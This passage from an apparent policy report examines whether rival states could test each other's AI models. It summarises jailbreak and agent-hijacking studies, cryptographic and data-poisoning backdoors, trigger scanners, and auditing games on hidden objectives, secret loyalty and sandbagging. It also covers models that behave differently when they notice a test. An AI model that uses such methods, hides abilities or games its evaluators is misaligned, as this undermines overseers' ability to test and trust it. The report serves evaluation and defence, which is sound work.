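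Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, is another possible obstacle, and SBS reports that Amodei has worried about it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Those talks were about coordinating on safety more broadly, and his remark doesn't explain what became of the testing contract.

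### What would carry over to states

Two governments could copy much of the 2025 procedure by testing through an API, running the same tests on their own models, and publishing on the same day. Showing each other the results beforehand would be especially useful, because the tested side could point out a misused tool or a misread refusal before it led to a public accusation.

Rival states would find it much harder to relax their filters for each other. Anthropic and OpenAI could lift some of theirs because neither expected the other to use the models for crime or war. The US government restricts Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved users at home, and unfiltered access would give Chinese state testers the abilities it is trying to withhold. If the filters stayed on, the testers would learn mostly about the filters and little about the model itself.

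The promise not to keep data would mean little between rival states. Companies can put it in a contract, and sue or cut off service if it is broken. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI planned to end access to its models for a coding tool that Musk's company SpaceX had bought, saying it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It let the November deadline pass without cutting the tool off, and in December it agreed to keep its models available there under stronger rules on how the models and their outputs are used, as The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports. No court could make a foreign intelligence service delete its logs, so a state would have to assume that the testers kept everything.

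Personal ties and shared customers also helped. Researchers from both companies had recently worked on a joint paper about monitoring models' reasoning, and Apollo Research, which had helped OpenAI design its scheming tests, helped arrange the exercise. Exaggeration would have been risky because many customers buy from both companies and could compare the two reports. Both companies wrote generously about each other's models. American and Chinese researchers have some links, such as joint papers and shared testing software, but government testers would answer to officials who often want bad news about the other side.

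Some of the companies' legal worries would be smaller for governments. Antitrust law wouldn't stop two governments from testing each other's models, and a ministry that ignored a rival's warning would be less exposed to lawsuits than a company. But private companies own the leading American models. If Chinese testers sent Anthropic a documented warning, Anthropic could face the same liability as if the warning had come from OpenAI.

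Leaving out unreleased models was already a serious gap in the companies' tests, since the July attack on Hugging Face involved an OpenAI model that the public couldn't use. OpenAI has since agreed to show some unreleased models to outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but those evaluators are independent organisations, not competitors. The gap would be much bigger in tests between states, because a defence ministry worries most about models that its rival's armed forces and intelligence services keep for themselves, and an agreement limited to commercial products would not cover those.

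## How do an attacker's time, queries and access change what is found?

Attackers find many more flaws when they have more tries, more time and deeper access to the model. A model can look safe after ten tries per request and badly flawed after ten thousand. When testers find nothing, the probability that they would have detected a flaw therefore depends on the test conditions as well as their skill. For closed models, the tested state or its companies would set most of those conditions.

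### Trying again

A language model's output is partly random, so a request it refuses once may succeed later. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) built an automated attack that exploits this. Their program took 159 harmful requests, made small random changes to how each was typed, and sent new versions until the model gave a harmful answer or the tries ran out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered, to 41% within 100 altered tries each, and to 78% within 10,000.

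Across many models, the results roughly followed a power law:

−ln(S) = a × N^(−b)

S is the share of requests that the model answers within N tries, and a and b are constants that differ between models. A curve through the two measured points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.277. For 10 tries, 3.2 × 10^(−0.277) is about 1.69, and e^(−1.69) is about 0.18, so the curve gives a success rate of about 18%. The table compares the curve with the success rates expected if every request were equally hard.

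| Tries per request | Fitted curve | If every request were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 100 | 41% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 78% | Almost 100% |

The last column shows the results if every try had a 0.53% chance of success on any request. The real attack starts faster, then slows down because it soon runs out of easy requests. A short test therefore finds many flaws, but each further batch takes about ten times as many tries as the one before.

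In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled each request as having its own chance of success. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of tries grows. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the attack from Hughes and colleagues did worse than another method on a single try but had overtaken it by the 15th try. Testers who get only one try per request may therefore pick the wrong attack.

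These forecasts may still be too low. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran similar attacks on small open-weight models and found that the power law's exponent changes as the number of tries grows. In his mathematical model, attack failures eventually fall faster than a fixed power law predicts. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models on which the attack worked best, which had hinted at this effect.

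Forecasting can make up for a limit on queries only if some attacks succeed, because if no request succeeds in the first 100 tries, there is no trend in success rates to extrapolate.

The tries must also be different. Sending the same text 1,000 times to a model that always gives the same reply amounts to one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) includes a simple check, which divides the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of tries. A result near 1 means the tries were separate. A state that claims 10,000 failed attempts on a rival's model could publish this ratio alongside the claim.

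### Hijacking agents

Repeated attempts also help attackers hijack AI agents. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers tried to make agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A single attempt at each task succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 attempts at each, the average chance of at least one success rose to 80%. If every attempt at every task had had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

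Attacks written for the particular model worked better than existing ones. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace. These attacks succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks the red-teamers had set aside. They also worked in simulated travel, Slack and banking settings that they weren't designed for.

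The American security company Gray Swan tested hijacking on a much larger scale in a public contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, and no model resisted every attack. Success rates ran from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas.

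If each independent attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a tester has a 39% chance of finding at least one working attack in 100 attempts and needs about 600 attempts for a 95% chance. A tester limited to 100 attempts would therefore be more likely than not to report that Opus 4.5 could not be hijacked.

Even those figures are optimistic for a tester who cares about one particular danger, because contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. A few skilled people also seem to have influenced the results disproportionately. In one respect the contest was easier than a real attack, because participants could read the whole conversation before planting their instructions and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

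CAISI, which helped analyse the data, argues that contests like this measure security better than fixed lists of known attacks because contestants keep adapting to the target. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on a model from the developer Reflection.

### Expert hours

For jailbreaks that take some invention, hours of skilled work are a better measure of an attacker's effort than queries. In May 2024, UK AISI tested four chatbots and got harmful answers 90 to 100% of the time by repeating simple attacks five times, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. The best-defended models have since become much harder to break.

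The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse on each. This took 10 minutes on the older system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours on the newer one, using a new method, or about 40 times as much effort. The institute links such progress to extra layers of filtering, better safety training and faster repairs.

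According to the same report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Progress was also uneven, with some recent models still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. It was often much easier to get models to answer questions outside biology, and open-weight models were jailbroken very quickly.

In 2026 UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that take an agent many steps. The six hours aren't directly comparable with the earlier seven, because this test covered hacking and the earlier one covered biology.

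An hour of expert time also includes a lot of automated work. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four UK AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they had a program send thousands of prompts until it complied. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If the tools keep improving, a figure in expert hours will go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

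A low-effort, systematic search can miss what experts would find in a few hours. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), testers at FAR.AI combined 67 mostly public jailbreak techniques. They tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance, and called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field.

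| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure, from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound on what this kind of search would cost if a universal jailbreak exists. It distinguishes the models well, but any government could afford it. The 1,000 random combinations that failed are also a tiny share of the more than 100 million that Timm and colleagues count. By the rule of three, those failures put the share of working combinations below about 0.3%, so about 300,000 working ones could remain.

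They found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, although UK AISI had found one in six hours. OpenAI had updated its safeguards after UK AISI's test, which may explain the difference. The leaderboard also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which a determined rival would use.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such adaptation matters. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hijacking, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In one case, existing attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and an adapted one more than 95%. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while people in a contest with over 500 participants collectively broke every case.

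These were mostly research defences, and the team usually attacked them one at a time. Companies combine several layers and can ban suspicious accounts. In the contest on Anthropic's prototype filters, participants spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which suggests that layered defences can hold up for much longer. But those hours came from 183 people of presumably mixed skill, each with their own approach, and nobody knows how many hours a specialist government team would need to match their effort.

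### What more access adds

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker a lot, even without access to the model's weights. One of the 12 defences runs an agent twice, the second time on a harmless task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. Nasr and colleagues got past it 76% of the time without using knowledge of its design. When they gave the attacking program full knowledge of the design, it learned to write instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%. A rival without the design would have seen attacks fail 24% of the time instead of 5%, and would have judged the system much safer than it was.

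Numerical scores help an attacker who would otherwise learn only that an attempt had failed. The team's program attacked four filters. It could read each filter's confidence that an input was malicious and keep the changes that lowered it. The program got past three filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The experiment didn't measure how much the scores contributed to this success. A model's output probabilities can guide a jailbreak in the same way.

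Access to a model's weights and the ability to fine-tune it help most in testing what the model can do, because testers can use them to remove its refusals. Removing a closed model's refusals through training, however, gives little evidence of what a criminal could do through the public service. A rival that wants to know whether the safeguards hold should test them through that service first, then use deeper access to find weaknesses faster.

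Having the weights doesn't guarantee better jailbreaks, though. Nasr and colleagues found that methods which calculate an attack from the weights are unreliable for language models, and they generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly. The weight-based methods also need many queries. One well-known version uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to produce a single short string. That is feasible for testers with their own copy of the model, but probably not for testers with a quota.

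Even the format in which testers are allowed to send text can matter. The best tool in the AuditBench experiment worked outside the usual chat format, so a tester restricted to an ordinary chat window couldn't have used it.

Training records can point testers to a flaw that no prompt has triggered, because suspicious examples in the data show them what to look for.

Testers also need time to build tools around the model. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the software that lets a model act as a hacking agent, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved agent needed about 13% as much text as the original to reach a 25% success rate. A rival that received the model on the morning of the test would get the lower score and might mistake it for the model's real ability.

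A rival without access to the strongest models could practise on weaker ones, but the attacks it develops there transfer poorly to the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had hijacked one model and tried them on others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight Chinese model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time.

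### A testing budget

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much evidence a null result provides after a given amount of work. Suppose again that a government puts the chance of a universal jailbreak at 0.4. If there is one, assume that it is equally likely to take an average of 7, 280 or 11,200 expert hours to find. Seven hours is roughly UK AISI's figure for the better-defended system of 2025, and the other two figures assume that defences improve by the same factor of 40 once more or twice more. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the probability of finding the jailbreak within h hours is 1 − e^(−h/T), where T is the average number of hours needed to find it.

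| Expert hours | Finds a 7-hour flaw | Finds a 280-hour flaw | Finds an 11,200-hour flaw | Overall detection probability | Chance of a flaw after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 5% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 76% | 4% | 0.1% | 27% | 0.33 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 30% | 1% | 44% | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 97% | 9% | 69% | 0.17 |

Ten hours of testing rules out little beyond the flaws an expert would find in a casual look. A hundred hours rules out the easy flaws and some of the moderately hard ones. It takes about 1,000 hours, or five people working full time for five weeks, to reach the detection probability of 0.7 used in the earlier examples. These estimates depend on the assumed difficulty of the flaws. A government that thought very hard flaws more likely would learn less from the same hours of testing, and better automated tools would shorten all the times.

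Money is unlikely to be the main limit. UK AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million of government funding, according to The Indian Express, so it could afford 1,000 hours of testing on an important model. A rival testing a closed model would be limited by how much testing the other state allowed.

A tested state that knows its own model's weaknesses could choose a limit that hides them. Suppose its engineers have found a jailbreak that takes outsiders about 280 hours to discover, and it offers the rival ten hours, which gives a 4% chance of finding the flaw. If the rival finds nothing, a well-informed observer would lower their estimate of the probability of a flaw only from 0.4 to 0.39, while someone who relied on the table would lower it to 0.33. A limit on queries can also hide weaknesses. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet example, a limit of 10 tries per request would have uncovered less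 than a quarter of what the attack found in 10,000.

Limits on running time can hide an ability in the same way. UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median was about 15 hours. With a five-hour limit, the testers would have recorded 12 failures and concluded that their prediction was right. A ten-hour limit would have missed at least half the successes. UK AISI ran the test without the usual safeguards and with nobody defending the network, but still called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

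A state may have honest reasons to keep testing short, such as the cost of running the model or the secrets that long access could expose. The rival can't tell these from a wish to hide something, so it should judge a null result by how much testing was allowed, whatever reason the state gives. The two sides would do better to agree on the testing budget before either knows the result. The budget would need to cover expert hours, preparation time, automated queries, running time and access to the model's internals, because a generous allowance of one can't always make up for a tight limit on another. Testers who report a null result should publish the budget with it.

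Part of the budget also has to be kept for checking repairs. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. A rival that had used up its permitted hours would likewise know that the flaw had existed but not whether the repair had worked.

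## Which flaws could no attacker find by probing?

Testers can't find a backdoor by probing if only the person who planted it can produce the trigger. More hours and queries help testers find a well-hidden jailbreak, but they barely improve the odds of finding a trigger protected by cryptography. In experiments, testers limited to prompts have often missed even hidden behaviours that lacked this protection.

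### A trigger only the key holder can make

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the central proof that undetectable backdoors are possible. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor and sells customers a tiny change to their application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

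In the simple version that the paper starts with, the company divides the numbers in an application into n groups and chooses a secret pattern of n bits. It adds a small circuit that computes one bit from each group and overrides the model's answer only if all n bits match the pattern. Any given application has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of matching, which is about one in 10⁶¹⁶ at the paper's example value of n = 2,048. A tester who had tried a billion billion applications every second since the universe began would have tried fewer than 10³⁶. The company, which knows the pattern, can make any application match by changing at most n numbers.

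Anyone who reads the weights in this version can see the pattern and use it. The full version therefore replaces the pattern with a digital signature, which software companies use to prove an update is really theirs. The owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but knowing the public key doesn't help anyone sign.

The backdoored model treats each input as a message, a bit giving the desired answer, and a signature. It then works as follows:

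1. A circuit inside the model uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid for that message and that bit.
2. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer in the bit.
3. If not, the model gives the answer the original model would have given.

Finding a trigger without the private key would mean forging a signature, so it is at least as hard as forgery. The proof assumes that testers have realistic computing power and that secure signatures exist. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on such functions. Widely used signature schemes aim to make the best known forgery take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3 × 10³⁸.

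The theorem applies to any training method. A tester who can only send queries can't tell the backdoored model from the original. A tester who has the weights still can't find a trigger, but may notice that the network contains a signature check, since this version of the backdoor doesn't hide it.

Seeing some triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. If a government found a triggered input in its logs after an attack, it could replay that input to prove the backdoor existed, but it couldn't produce a trigger for a different input.

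The owner of a closed model could plant a backdoor without altering the model. Ordinary software on its servers could check each prompt for a signature before passing it on, and remote testers would see the same replies as if the backdoor were in the model itself. Testers who later got the weights would find nothing wrong with them.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for a narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen weights that training doesn't change. They showed how to plant a backdoor in these networks that even someone with the weights and the training data can't detect. The company uses the agreed data and follows the agreed method exactly, but tampers with the random numbers. To notice, a tester would have to solve a problem as hard as the ones behind encryption designed to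 withstand quantum computers. The disadvantage for the company is that anyone who has seen one triggered input can make others.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to networks with many layers. The first layer must still be random and fixed, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. If the first layer also compresses its input heavily, even a tester with unlimited computing power would have very little chance of telling the backdoored network from an honest one. The backdoor lets its maker find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. The maker could use this to get something past an image-screening system, for example.

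*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) proposed a method for language models based on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can read how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, and point out that even the models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled circuits.

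None of these stronger proofs covers a language model trained in the ordinary way, where training adjusts every layer. Nobody has shown that a model like DeepSeek or Claude could contain a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who can inspect the weights, but nobody has ruled it out.

### Backdoors in language models

The weaker guarantee, that nobody can find the trigger even if the check for it is visible, seems possible in language models. Draguns and colleagues achieved it in 2024 by writing a cryptographic check directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

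Planting a trigger through training data is easier. Researchers at UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They added documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to the training data. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and otherwise behaved normally, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

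The researchers chose gibberish, which is harmless, because it is easy to measure. In a separate experiment, they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the model then complied with them whenever the trigger appeared. The largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so the figure of 250 may not hold for them.

If it roughly holds, a developer could honestly publish a clean report on a model with a backdoor that a stranger had planted through a few hundred web pages. The testing state could also plant the pages itself, wait for its rival to train on them, and announce the trigger as a discovery. Anyone could reproduce the flaw, but the tested state would struggle to prove who had planted it.

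Triggers planted by poisoning the training data don't have the protection of a digital signature. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only supply training examples marked as triggers or non-triggers. Training on those examples teaches the model the rule that separates the two, so anyone with the weights and as many marked examples could repeat the training and learn the rule too. A rule too hard for a defender to learn this way would also have been too hard for the model. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from a defender with enough examples.

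A rival with no prior information has no examples of triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide any. The result is therefore most useful when an attack has left triggers in someone's logs or when the testers can search the training data. It doesn't apply when a state writes a key directly into its own model's weights.

### Scanning for triggers

Scanners try to recover a trigger without being given examples. Models tend to memorise their training data, so Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* lets the suspect model generate text freely and looks for fragments of the poisoned examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models poisoned so that the trigger always produced the same output, and none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the false alarm rate could still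 be as high as about 20%.

The scanner works mainly on fixed trigger phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's underlying method on a backdoor triggered by conversations involving an obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 free-text samples drawn from the model was related to the backdoor.

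*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that reads a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights without running the model. The method identified a word or word fragment from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two models that are tiny by current standards. It did worse on eight models trained to evade it. Their weights still contained traces of the trigger, but the method no longer ranked it first overall.

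Scanners like these are not guaranteed to find a flaw, and a state that knew which scanner its rival used could train its model to evade it. They also require the model's weights, or at least the ability to sample from the model without its usual chat format. For now, that makes them more useful to American testers than to Chinese ones.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A government that wants to use a foreign model may care less about whether the model has backdoors than about disabling any that exist. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

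Their method builds on an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers but gives a wrong answer for 15% of possible inputs, and a saboteur may have made it fail on the sum you need. To get x + y, you pick a random number u, ask for x + u and y − u, and then ask for the sum of the two answers. Because u is random, the saboteur can't know which sums you will ask for. Each round uses the program three times, so a round goes wrong at most about 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³). If you run 101 rounds with different random numbers and take the most common answer, the chance of error falls to at most about 1%.

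The 2024 paper proves that a version of this works on machine learning models using only queries, provided the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has a formula like that for good replies to an email, so the proof doesn't extend to chatbots.

For language models, the evidence is only experimental. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a training method that made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors in their experiments. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how an American government research programme on planted triggers shifted from detecting them towards neutralising them.

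A backdoor can be built to survive further training. Such training changes weights that affect the model's answers on the training examples. None of those examples contains a valid signature, so a signature check gives the same result on all of them and training provides no signal to change it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that any network can be rebuilt so that further training doesn't change it. The rebuilt network takes a majority vote among three copies of the original. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so the output stays the same and the training procedure makes no changes.

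Cleaning a copy also tells the testing state nothing about the original, which the tested state can go on using.

### Searching for a planted objective

A hidden behaviour may not need a secret phrase to trigger it. A developer could have trained a model towards an undisclosed objective, which testers would have to infer from how the model behaves. Researchers study this in auditing games, where one team trains a model to hide something and another team tries to find out what.

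In the best-known game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a language model to please the automated scorer used in its training, even in ways users wouldn't want. They report that four teams investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that simply asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

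Four teams and one model are too few to tell whether the weights or the data mattered more. In Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench experiment, tools that look inside the model did worse than the best prompting tools. The internal tools raised the AI investigator's success rate from 40% to 47% on one group of easier models, but often lowered it on harder ones. The investigator sometimes ignored a tool's output or failed to draw a conclusion from it. Skilled people might have done better with the same tools.

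In a test closer to what a rival state would fear, Lamerton and Roger trained three models from Alibaba's Qwen family to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user with extreme views mentioned a violent act that would help the politician, the models encouraged it about 70% of the time. In similar conversations that didn't meet these conditions, they did so at most 2.5% of the time.

Auditors using five prompting methods detected nothing, even when they knew which kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. Each of these results comes from only 30 replies, so a method could still work up to about 10% of the time. Detection rose to at most 17% when the auditors knew which politician the model favoured. A Chinese team testing an American model might have a similar advantage, because it would probably check first for loyalty to the American government, but it could still easily miss the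 behaviour.

Searching the training data worked better. The researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying the conversations were in samples of 100 from the training data. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three worst-rated conversations was. These numbers are tiny, but one suspicious example is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more careful attacker could write training data that looks innocent.

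### Hiding an ability

A state could also train its model to sandbag (hide an ability by deliberately underperforming) on a rival's tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that UK AISI ran on this. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

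The investigators spent 160 hours prompting the models, reading the results and measuring the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two cheats and accusing all three honest models. With 80 more hours and the ability to train the models, they got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Undoing the underperformance worked much better than detecting it. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both cheating models performed at full strength. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had cheated. But a rival that wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof, because it can train the model on a few correct answers and record the score.

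The method works only if the tester already knows a correct answer, and the tasks in the game all had clear ones. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a password may be easier to get around than a model's own reasons for underperforming.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they notice they are being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite research showing this in leading models, and Fangcun suspected it in DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. It works like a backdoor triggered by the absence of any sign of a test, but nobody has to plant it. Testers can't get round it by sending more prompts, because the prompts themselves may reveal the test.

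A company can make its tests look more realistic by copying tasks from its own customers' records. A rival state usually has no such records for a foreign closed model, so its tests will tend to look more artificial.

### Shrinking the blind spot

In the earlier example, probing could not find half of the possible flaws, so more probing could not bring the chance of a flaw below 0.25. Lowering it further would require deeper access.

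Testers who have the model's weights can run scanners, look for circuits that resemble a signature check, and train the model to bring out hidden abilities. But they still can't find a signature trigger, and for unusual designs with a random first layer, they may not even be able to tell that a backdoor exists.

Training records can expose flaws that came in through the data, including ones the developer doesn't know about. Kaneko's result suggests that testers with enough poisoned documents could work out a complicated trigger rule. But a developer can edit the weights after training, which leaves no trace in the data, and a dishonest developer could also hand over edited records.

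Witnessed training could in principle deal with both problems. The rival would watch the training or get mathematical proof that the final weights came from the declared data and method. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this isn't enough on its own, because a developer can hide a backdoor just through its choice of the random numbers used in training. They suggest letting the verifier supply the numbers, making the developer prove that it drew them properly, or having several parties generate them together.

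Two rival states could do the last of these fairly simply. Each picks a random number and gives the other a cryptographic hash of it, which fixes the choice without revealing it. They then reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes, and use the sum to generate all the randomness for training. Neither can steer the result, provided that both reveal their numbers.

The mathematical proofs take much more computation than the training itself. They also work best when both sides have agreed on a standard training method in advance, but leading developers use their own methods. A state can witness a training run only while it is happening, so for existing models, a rival would have only the weights and whatever records the developer kept.

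## Can a state that is behind in AI test one that is ahead?

A state whose models are several months behind can still find ways past a stronger model's safeguards, because skilled people can do much of this work with public attack tools. Measuring what the stronger model can do will be much harder. By most estimates China is behind the United States, and Chinese testers also have far less access to the best American models than American testers have to Chinese ones.

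### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most recent estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into an index. For each day, it works out how long ago the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model available that day, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025 the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook OpenAI's GPT-4.

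CAISI used more than its test of DeepSeek V4 to estimate the gap between American and Chinese models. It scored 35 models on 16 benchmarks and fitted a trend line through each country's leading models. The American line is roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, but it used a lenient rule. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations of Epoch's index, each based on a random resample of the benchmark scores. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.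 The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The British estimate covers only hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several long attacks against simulated networks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the 32-step company network attack that the institute later used to test Kimi K3. The institute summarises the lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the 32-step attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest American models at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag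 on that test was longer than the summary's range.

The estimates differ partly because Chinese models do better on some kinds of test than others. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to score worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. CAISI uses some unpublished tests, which may be why its estimate is higher. The gap also seems wider on long tasks. Using outside data from 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that open models trailed by four months on a general index and by up to eight on tests of how long a task a model can complete.

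Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed", and Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. But a small lead in score can still mean a long lag in time. GPT-5.5, for example, scores only about 5% higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index.

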